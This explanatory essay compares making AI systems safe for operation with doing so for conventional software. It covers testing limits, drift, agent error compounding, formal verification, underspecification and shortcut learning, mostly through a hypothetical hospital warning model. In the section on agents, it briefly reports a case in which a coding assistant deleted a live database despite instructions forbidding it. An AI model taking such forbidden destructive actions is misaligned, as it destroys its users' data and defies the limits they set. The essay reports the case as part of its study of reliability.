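# Why moving AI systems from prototype to safe operation is harder than for conventional software

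## What separates a prototype from a system in operation

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a learned model together with the data supply, code, tools and people around it. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. Developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Conventional software follows explicit rules that people wrote. Most AI systems also contain a good deal of conventional software, so the contrast applies between parts of a single product as much as between products.

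Both AI systems and conventional software usually start as a prototype, a version that works on selected data or tasks and that nobody depends on yet. A pilot gives it to real users for a limited trial. In operation, which engineers call "production", people or other systems rely on its output from day to day. In *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018) drew on seven machine-learning projects and judged that a prototype is easy to build compared with a production-ready system. Many engineers would say the same of conventional software, so the dispute is over whether the gap is larger for AI, and why.

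### One ward, two programs

A hypothetical hospital wants to predict which patients will soon get dangerously worse. Two data scientists collect five years of ward records and mark every patient who died or went to intensive care within a day of a given reading. They fit a model to most of the records and hold out the rest as a test set. The model's score on the test set is an estimate of how well it will do on new patients, and the score is good. At this stage the model is a file on a laptop, the records are complete and tidy, and if the program crashes, one of the data scientists restarts it.

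The same hospital already has a conventional program for the job. It adds points for a fast pulse, low blood pressure and so on, and pages a nurse when the total reaches five. Doctors chose the rules and a programmer coded them.

In the pilot, the model runs on one ward for three months, now with live data and users. Blood results arrive hours late, somebody enters a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, and a pulse sensor slips off a finger. A nurse with eight other patients has to decide what to do in the next ten minutes about a predicted risk of 0.7, and a nurse who has answered six false alarms may not hurry to the seventh. The data scientists are still close by and fix many of these problems by hand.

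In operation, the model runs on every ward, day and night, without its developers present. It takes inputs from the hospital's record system and sends alarms through the paging system, and the suppliers of both change their products on their own schedules. The developers also issue updates. Each time they refit the model to newer records, they in effect produce a new program, with some errors removed and perhaps others introduced. Someone also now has a duty to answer for harm. If a patient dies and no alarm sounded, the family will want to know whether the fault lay with the provider (the organisation that supplied the system) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it, here the hospital).

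Nearly all of this applies to the points program too. Late blood results make its totals wrong, a change to the record system can break it, and the family's question is just as pressing. So a list of all the obstacles to getting a prototype into use on a ward is little evidence about AI in particular.

### Specified and learned behaviour

The two programs differ more plainly in how people build and check them. The points program starts from a specification, a statement of what it must do that is exact enough to test against. One rule in it is to add two points for a pulse above 110. A tester enters a pulse of 111 and looks for two points. If only one appears, the programmer can find the line that deals with pulse and correct it. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (SDLC means "software development lifecycle"), describes the premise behind this method,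 which is that the code fully determines the behaviour and the same input in the same state gives the same output. Tests can therefore compare the code with the specification.

Nobody can write that kind of specification for the learned model. If the doctors had known the exact rule that links a patient's readings to the next day's outcome, they would not have needed to fit a model. They can, however, specify an acceptable score. In Alenezi's formal version, a specification consists of a fixed set of evaluation cases, a list of measures such as accuracy, delay or cost, and a threshold for each measure. A system passes if it meets every threshold on those cases. Because the cases are a sample, the verdict can be wrong, and it takes statistical theory to work out how much it can prove about later failures. The verdict also applies to more than the code, because the system's behaviour depends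 jointly on the code, the data, the parameters, the computing environment and, where the model works from written instructions, the wording of those instructions (the "prompt"). A change to any of them can alter the output.

Faults are also harder to trace. Arpteg and colleagues describe a project that used a neural network, a type of learned model, to value property for Swedish banks. While tidying the code, the team accidentally changed one line, so that a setting controlling whether the data was shuffled went from false to true. The program kept running, and the only symptom was a markedly worse score. The team lost several days finding the cause. In a weather-forecasting project from the same study, the output had very poor resolution for no obvious reason. The team ran several hundred experiments over two weeks before tracing the problem to one over-aggressive step in the network's design.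 When the problem lies in the training examples, there may be no faulty line of code to find.

This contrast makes conventional software look somewhat better than it is. Many ordinary programs have a vague specification or none, and a large old one can confuse everyone who works on it. The points program may also predict poorly even if its code is perfectly correct, since a tester can show that a fast pulse adds two points, but not that two is the right number. Still, the most defensible difference seems to be that the points program raises two separate questions, whether the code follows the rule and whether the rule is any good, and the first has a definite answer. The learned model has no written rule for its code to follow, so the only question is how well it predicts.

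### What can change after the test

A test score measures how a model performs on the cases in the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a model and those it receives in use, as when a hospital applies a model built on adult records to teenagers. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after release. For example, over several winters a hospital's patients may become older and frailer than those in the records. Alenezi points out that drift can push a system outside its acceptable range even when nobody has changed any part of it. The points program can become outdated in the same way, but a doctor can read its rules and see which ones no longer suit the patients.

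Noticing the decline requires ground truth, the correct answer for each case, which often arrives late or never. Suppose an alarm sounds, a nurse gives fluids and the patient stays well. Nobody can know whether the patient would have got worse without the fluids, so nobody can tell whether the alarm was right.

Some systems also show non-determinism, which means that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a large language model (a learned model that produces text) received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model was set always to take the most probable next piece of text, so chance should have played no part, yet it gave 80 different answers. All the answers agreed for the first 102 pieces of text, after which 992 gave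 the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The differences arose because the server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and because the hardware rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the choice of a word. When the company rewrote the routines that do this arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. This sort of non-determinism therefore comes from how companies run the models, and they can remove it if they accept slower processing.

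The newest complication is the agent, an AI system that completes a task by taking a series of actions through tools. An agent that rearranges a clinic's appointments might read the calendar, write to patients and cancel bookings, all from one instruction. Barke and Murali (2026) observe in *Agents as Software* that an agent's "program" is spread across prompts, tools, memories and workflows, which makes its behaviour difficult to inspect through ordinary testing alone. Because an agent acts, its mistakes can also do direct damage. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an example in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

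Rabanser and colleagues distinguish an agent's average success rate from its reliability, which is how consistently and predictably it does what it should. One of their reliability measures is consistency. To compute it, they run each task several times, calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and average the result over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed half the time can have very different scores. An agent that completes the same half of the tasks on every run scores 1, because *p* is always 1 or 0. An agent that completes every task on half of its runs scores 0, because *p* is always 0.5. A clinic could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

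A demonstration tends to hide these differences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the typical research prototype as running in a cooperative environment, with well-formed inputs, working tools and a patient observer who restarts it after a failure. Many conventional prototypes fit this description too. But an observer who restarts a non-deterministic agent may get a better run by chance and learn nothing about how often the agent fails.

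### Why a good score can mean mostly false alarms

For a warning system, "how good is it?" has several answers. Sensitivity is the share of patients who do get worse for whom the alarm sounds. Specificity is the share of patients who stay stable for whom it keeps quiet. Neither is quite what the nurse wants to know, which is how likely a given alarm is to be right. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all patients who get worse. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI, derive it from Bayes' theorem:

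$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se \times P}{Se \times P + (1 - Sp) \times (1 - P)}$$

Here *Se* is the sensitivity, *Sp* the specificity and *P* the base rate. The numerator is the share of all patients who get a correct alarm, and the denominator adds the share who get a false one.

Suppose the data scientists made up their test set so that half the patients in it got worse, in order to have enough bad outcomes to study, while on the real wards only one patient in twenty does. A guide for developers of medical tests, *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* (2020), works through these two base rates for a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Applied to the ward, the arithmetic looks like this:

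| Per 1,000 patients | Test set | Wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get worse | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 45 |
| False alarms | 100 | 190 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 19% |

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns, but on the wards four in five of its alarms would be false. Even a better model gives mostly false alarms when the condition is rare enough. Fazilati and colleagues calculate that with sensitivity and specificity both at 99%, and a base rate of 0.5%, only 33% of positive results are correct. The same formula applies to the points program and to blood tests, so the problem is not specific to AI. It does explain how developers can report a test result honestly and still give the hospital a system that its nurses learn to ignore.

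### What "harder" could mean

In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the US standards institute, officially backed a version of the claim that moving an AI system from prototype to safe operation is harder than doing the same for conventional software. The framework lists risks that are "new or increased" compared with traditional software, including data that may not represent the setting of use, ground truth that may not exist, more frequent maintenance because of drift, failures that are harder to predict in large models, and underdeveloped testing standards. The list gives no figures and does not separate new risks from increased ones. Alenezi reviewed the research and concluded that the direction of the change is well established but that its size has not been sufficiently quantified.

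Part of the trouble is that "harder" can mean at least four things:

- Getting the system ready takes more work, for instance in collecting and cleaning five years of ward records.
- On the day of release, people have less certainty about what the system will do.
- Keeping it safe after release takes more work, including the accumulating upkeep that engineers call technical debt.
- When it does harm, it is less clear who is responsible.

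An AI system can be harder than conventional software in one sense and easier in another, so evidence about one sense is not evidence about the others. A committee of doctors might argue over a points-based program for a year, while two data scientists fit a model in a month. The model would take less work to build, but the hospital would know less about how it would behave on a patient unlike any in the records than it would about the points-based program.

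Conventional software can also be hard to operate safely. Arpteg and colleagues recall that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code came back into use in its hand-written, readable software. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a target that conventional engineering pursues with strict certification. How much harder AI systems are to operate safely therefore depends heavily on which conventional system they are compared with. Organisations also tend to choose learned models for jobs that no one knows how to write rules for, so some of the difficulty comes from the job and would exist whatever the method. To find out what AI itself adds, the hospital would have to run the model and the points program on the same wards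 and count the work and the failures of each. Few studies make such a comparison.

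## Theory: how much testing can prove about later failures

The hospital could work out how much a test of either program can prove, even without a side-by-side trial. The limit comes from probability theory and applies to any system that testers judge only by its outputs, whether or not anyone wrote its rules.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a program gets through 3,000 trials without a failure. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare fault can easily stay hidden that long. If the program fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out, the 95% upper bound, comes from solving

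$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100, and about 3,000 support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the one-in-1,000 claim would then need about 4,700 trials.

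That can require a lot of patients. Suppose the data scientists wanted to show that an exceptionally good model misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the patients who get worse. Only those patients count as trials. If one patient in twenty gets worse, the hospital would have to follow about 60,000 patients to see 3,000 who do, and the model would have to catch all 3,000.

The arithmetic also rests on assumptions that real tests often break. The trials have to be independent, and 3,000 hourly readings from 60 patients are not, because a model that misjudges a patient's heart condition at noon will probably misjudge it again at one o'clock. The test cases have to resemble the cases the system will handle in use, in the same proportions. The system also has to stay the same throughout. If data scientists refit the model after 2,999 clean trials, strictly speaking they have a new, untested program.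 Finally, somebody has to notice each failure, because an unnoticed failure counts as a clean trial.

All of this also applies to the points program. But if a programmer changes the line that deals with pulse, a colleague can read the code, see that the blood-pressure rule is unchanged, and reasonably keep the old test results for that rule. Refitting a model can change all of its parameters at once, so it is much harder to tell which old results still hold.

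### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose the hospital also has a model that detects fallen patients in camera images. It is right 98% of the time by day and 80% of the time at night. The developers' test set contains 10% night images, so the model scores 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%. On the wards, half the images are taken at night, and accuracy drops to 89%. The error rate nearly triples, from 3.8% to 11%, although the model is the same. A bigger test set with the same mix would only have made the 96.2% estimate more precise.

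They could have avoided the mistake by scoring day and night separately and letting the hospital weight the two scores by its own mix of day and night images. This takes more data. If 10% of the images in a failure-free run of 3,000 were taken at night, there are only 300 night images, so the upper bound on the night failure rate is one in 100. This method also works only for conditions that somebody thought to record. If no test image came from a ward with dim blue lighting, the score provides no evidence about that ward.

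Conventional software can have the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), explains that a program is either correct or incorrect for any given input, whereas a worn part fails at random. The randomness in a program's failures comes from its surroundings, which supply the inputs, so its failure rate depends on where people use it. If the points program had a bug that affected only patients over 100, it would fail more often in a geriatric hospital.

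### Errors over many steps

An agent may need dozens of steps to complete a task, and one bad step can spoil the result. If an agent is right 99% of the time at each step, and errors are independent and never corrected, it has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without an error and about a 37% chance of completing 100. To have a 99% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, it would need an error rate of no more than about one in 5,000 steps. By the 3/*n* bound, it would take about 15,000 steps without an error to show that the rate was that low.

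*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this formula only as a baseline, because errors may depend on one another and agents sometimes repair them. With the error rate still at 1% for every step, all the errors could fall in the same 1% of runs, as they might if the agent occasionally misreads the instruction at the start. The other 99% of runs would then be clean. If no run contained more than one error, half of all runs would contain one. A 1% per-step error rate is therefore compatible with a clean-run rate anywhere from 50% to 99%.

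Clustered errors look better by this count, but they make the failed runs worse. A clinic might prefer an agent that gets one appointment time wrong in 40% of runs to one that cancels every booking in 1% of them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that real outcomes look more like the clustered case. Agents tend either to do fine or to fail catastrophically, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers these failures.

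Recovering from errors matters at least as much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. In its example, at each step a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05. An agent that never repairs errors avoids failure over 50 steps in 43% of runs. If it repairs an outstanding error with probability 0.5 at each step, it avoids failure in 88%.

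*ReflectPO* (2026) examined how well Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from its errors on two sets of multi-step tasks. On one set, 96% of runs contained at least one error. The model later repaired only about 19% of its faulty steps, and it corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that had any. Another AI model judged the results, and larger agents may well do better. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs by other agents, which seldom noticed their errors and in many cases never recovered from the first one. Task difficulty may explain some of this, since a hard task can both cause errors and make them difficult to repair.

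Success rates fall with task length roughly as the simple formula predicts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 runs and compared how well several curves fitted them. The geometric curve, in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the model was nearly perfect up to some critical length and then failed abruptly, which tests on only short tasks would not have revealed.

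Other researchers measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, or the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task. The agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and it would reach 99% success only on tasks of under a minute.

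The data do not quite fit a constant hazard, which predicts that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which they succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that it was four to six times shorter. Ord has since concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. The agent fails the hard tasks early, so the tasks still running after an hour are mostly easy ones, and the hazard appears to fall even if it does not fall within any single task. Kwa and colleagues also had too few tasks to measure with confidence how long a task agents could complete 95% of the time. This gap is more serious for someone who wants to rely on an agent, since a hospital, for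 example, would probably want better than 95%.

### Testing has the same limit for conventional software

Conventional programs have to run for far more steps without failing than any of these agents. Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second on a ten-hour flight, or 360,000 inputs. For the chance of failure per flight to be one in a billion, the chance per input has to be below about three in a thousand trillion. The formula is the same as for the agent, but *p* is much smaller.

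Nobody can demonstrate by testing that a program fails only about once in ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy of such a program would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With ten copies the wait would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies 114 years. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this, the copies would have to run without a failure for about three times as long.

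Butler and Finelli also examine two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate drops as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

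The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers working from one specification tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

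The case against relying on tests alone was made before anyone worried about language models. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is a little more hopeful and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

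Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow programs. If a program receives one input a month in use, and testers can run ten inputs a second, they could test it to even the flight-control standard in about 16 days. This exception helps the points program more than the learned model. The written rules give the correct total for any set of readings a tester invents, so another program can check millions of cases overnight. Testers have to check the learned model's predictions against what happened to real patients, and the hospital has those outcomes only for patients it has treated.

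### What engineers gain by looking inside

If testing cannot certify an aircraft's software, engineers need another reason to trust it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes the usual process. Engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, even when it works as intended, and decide how much risk is tolerable. They then add functions that reduce the risk, and use stricter methods to build the functions that safety depends on most. They rely on the strictness of these methods because nobody can measure the failure rate.

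The points program shows how knowledge of the code lets engineers draw conclusions about cases they have not tried. Its specification gives the correct result for a pulse of 111, and its code keeps the pulse rule separate from the others. If a reviewer has read the code and found that the rule makes a single comparison, a few tests around 110 can stand in for every possible pulse. A proof would cover every input without any tests.

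Engineers can read every parameter of a learned medical model and still usually be unable to tell what it will do with the next patient. Khlaaf writes that the design of such a model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". In 2023 Khlaaf judged that many of the standard techniques for checking software, including automated code analysis and formal proof, did not carry over to learned models, and that equivalents were missing or still being developed.

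All of these methods still apply to the conventional code around the model, which can itself be dangerous. Khlaaf mentions a case where an ordinary numerical error in the code caused uncontrolled acceleration. Engineers can also use conventional code to restrain a model. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend sending an agent's actions through a separate checkpoint that the agent cannot alter. The clinic could write a rule that no agent may cancel more than five appointments an hour without a person's approval. Engineers could test this rule and even prove that it holds whatever the agent does, but it would not stop the agent from cancelling the wrong appointments within that limit.

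### Cheaper proofs of conventional code

Until recently, formal verification (proving mathematically that code has a stated property) was too expensive for most software. A standard example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Experts took years to prove that, for every input, the code does exactly what its specification requires.

AI has reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely shared software libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks. It started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of automatically generated inputs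 and watch for crashes. A fuzz test tries only a sample of the possible inputs, so at best it can provide something like the 3/*n* bound. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash or a memory error, in some cases after fixing bugs. A separate proof-checking program confirmed each proof.

The proofs assume a particular type of chip and a simplified model of the operating system, and they do not rule out other kinds of bug, so a library could pass and still return wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is stating the right thing to prove. In their example, an AI system had to put into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared *x* to be a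 whole number without flagging it. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable.

To verify a property, "we need to have a property to verify", as Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. This is a nuisance for conventional software and a much bigger obstacle for the ward model. Engineers could state and prove that the points program adds two points for every pulse above 110. For the learned model, they could perhaps state that a higher pulse never lowers the predicted risk. But the hospital cares about whether the alarm sounds for patients who will get worse. That depends on the patients as much as the program, so no proof about code can establish it for either the learned model or the points program. Easier proofs therefore widen the gap between conventional software and AI systems only in how confident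 engineers can be that code follows its rules. They also help AI systems wherever those contain conventional code.

### Could certifiers treat a learned model like hardware?

Regulators certify hardware even though it also fails unpredictably. A manufacturer can run a thousand pumps for a year, count how many break, and fit a spare in case one fails in use. By this reasoning, engineers already have the statistics to deal with uncertainty about a learned model.

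The pumps, however, fail from physical causes such as wear, and two pumps with separate power supplies seldom fail at the same moment, so a spare greatly reduces the risk. Identical copies of a learned model given the same readings will normally make the same mistake, so a spare copy adds almost no protection. Different agents built on the same model have a milder version of this problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents failed together so often that multiplying their separate failure rates underestimated the chance of a joint failure, much as Knight and Leveson found for programs written by different people.

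Pan and colleagues still believe that most of reliability engineering can be adapted. They require every claim to state its definition of failure, the conditions it covers and the evidence for it, and they treat the evidence as out of date once the model, its data or its tools change in a way that matters. They try this out on self-driving cars that four companies tested on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019, counting a failure each time a car left self-driving mode, which is called a disengagement.

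| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | No clear change |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | Down 7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | Down 14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | No clear change |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. The analysis also shows measurable improvement at two of the companies. It shows that ordinary reliability statistics work on an AI system when someone has recorded both the failures and the amount of use. It does not measure safety, since most disengagements are not crashes and a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over.

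Khlaaf takes nearly the opposite view of hardware methods. One tool Pan and colleagues adapt is a standard table of the ways each part can fail, with causes and effects. Khlaaf argues that such tools assume parts break at random, whereas software fails because of its design, and that they tend to miss failures that emerge from the system as a whole. Khlaaf seems right that engineers cannot learn from a failure rate what is wrong with a design. But the rate can still be meaningful when nothing breaks at random because, as Butler and Finelli explained, the inputs arrive at random. Both sides agree that the rate holds only for a stated mix of inputs. Khlaaf wants developers to define the conditions a system is for, as makers of self-driving cars do when they approve a car for highways in clear weather but not for city streets. Aviation regulators, Khlaaf notes, also approve a particular design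 for particular requirements and never a "generic" aircraft.

The hardware comparison therefore holds for modest claims. With a fixed model, stated conditions and enough patients, a hospital could show that a given failure happens in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Testing could not show a rate anywhere near one in a billion. The makers of conventional software can't show that by testing either, so they have to rely on specifications, reviews and proofs. Butler and Finelli concede that no experiment can establish which of these methods works best at such low failure rates. Conventional software has better arguments for its safety at that level, but nobody has measured the advantage.

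Theory also cannot supply the numbers that go into its formulas. Accuracy falls to 89% if half the images were taken at night, but only a hospital's records can show how many were. Such records hardly exist for agents. Pan and colleagues report that registries of agent incidents describe what went wrong but don't record how many tasks the agents attempted, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

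## Experiments: equal scores, different behaviour

Experiments can show whether two systems with the same test score behave very differently in use. The two best-known experiments date from 2018 and 2020 and use image classifiers, while newer ones run AI agents on the same task several times. None includes a conventional program, so any comparison with conventional software rests partly on argument.

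### Fifty copies of one model

Training a model involves some chance, because the parameters start at random values and the examples are used in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and developers usually pick it arbitrarily. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested how much the seed matters. They trained an image classifier called ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the seed. They also trained thirty copies of BiT, a bigger model. These copies all started from one model already trained on a much larger collection, and they differed only in the last stage of training.

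The copies of each model scored almost the same on the standard test set. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use test sets built to differ from the training data in a particular way. Some contained damaged versions of the same photographs. Another, ObjectNet, showed everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The spread in this table is the standard deviation in percentage points, which is roughly how far a typical copy's score was from the average.

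| Test images | ResNet-50 average | Spread | BiT average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The drop in the averages is ordinary distribution shift, but the spread in scores is surprising. It was about 24 times as large on pixelated images as on the standard ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about ten percentage points apart on the pixelated images, where the average was under 20%. A copy's score on the standard images barely predicted its score on the damaged ones.

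D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. The training and test data are not enough to single out one model. Many sets of parameters fit them equally well, and the seed determines which set the developers get. Suppose that in the hospital's records a fast pulse and fast breathing nearly always occur together. One copy of the ward model might rely mostly on pulse and another mostly on breathing, and both would score equally well on the test set. On a ward where many patients take beta blockers, which slow the pulse, the first copy would miss patients that the second would catch.

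Simple models with readable formulas can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 formulas that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together, so each formula could use a different variant from the same cluster. The formulas did about equally well on British people, whose data they were built from, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. A formula's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

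The experiments also included models meant for real clinics. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set. There were fewer of these photographs, but that could not easily explain the whole difference. Two of the copies gave similarly accurate probabilities for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in accuracy on the unfamiliar one. A clinic that bought a new camera could therefore get good or bad results depending on a number the developers had picked arbitrarily.

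How much this matters in ordinary use is less certain. The photographs were damaged at the test's most severe setting, and on the more natural ObjectNet images the spread for ResNet-50 only doubled. In a similar trial with ten skin-condition models, accuracy varied noticeably within several skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation. The exception was one skin type, a result the researchers call exploratory.

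Underspecification also occurs in conventional software, because two teams can write different programs from one specification and both programs can pass the same tests. But when the programs disagree, somebody can look up the right answer in the specification. By contrast, the only practical way to choose between 50 copies of ResNet-50 is to run a different test.

### Do bigger models settle on the same solution?

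The 2020 models are small by current standards, so the finding may no longer hold. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models that differed only in their seed. The training text made statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave a city's coordinates, so a model had to form something like an internal map to do well.

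Each model then received further training on a new task, working out the angle between two lines that connect cities. In every training example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model got 89% right on new examples of this kind. On examples that mixed the two groups, the models scored between 7% and 50%, and only 15 of the 278 reached 30%. Picking the models that had done best in the original training would hardly have helped, since only two of the best 27 were among those 15, about as many as a random draw would give.

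Yang and Park also traced the cause to the models' internal maps of the cities. When they copied a good model's map into two poor models, their scores rose to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs, the outputs became more alike but the scores stayed at the bottom. So two models can give nearly the same answers while relying on different internal maps, and the difference may appear only when someone gives them a new task.

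There is some evidence that larger models are less sensitive to the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models that differed only in their seed. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. This is only partly reassuring, because the study compared predictions about text, and Yang and Park found that models could agree on most of their training text and still differ on a new task. Training the largest models dozens of times to check would be extremely expensive.

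Underspecification also makes it harder to tell whether one model is better than another. If two copies of the same model, trained from different random seeds, can differ by a statistically significant margin, a new model may outscore an old one only because of its seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to the usual calculation for medical imaging and shows by simulation that claiming a real improvement then requires more evidence.

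### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A model can also do well on a test for a bad reason. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) covers 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

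A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The reason seems to be that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any X-rays, would have scored 0.861. The model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Much of its 0.931 therefore came from telling the two hospitals apart.

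A separate model correctly identified the hospital in over 99.9% of images from both places. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average nearly three-quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

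| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | At NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, identifying the hospital did not help the model, and it did about as well in Indiana as on its home test. Unequal rates raised its home score but lowered its Indiana score. A developer who looked only at the home scores would have chosen the model that did worst in Indiana.

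Researchers call this shortcut learning, meaning that a model relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in use. Unlike underspecification, it would usually persist after retraining with a new seed because the shortcut improves the test score, so the developers would have to change the data. The two problems can overlap. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied on gender stereotypes about jobs far more than others.

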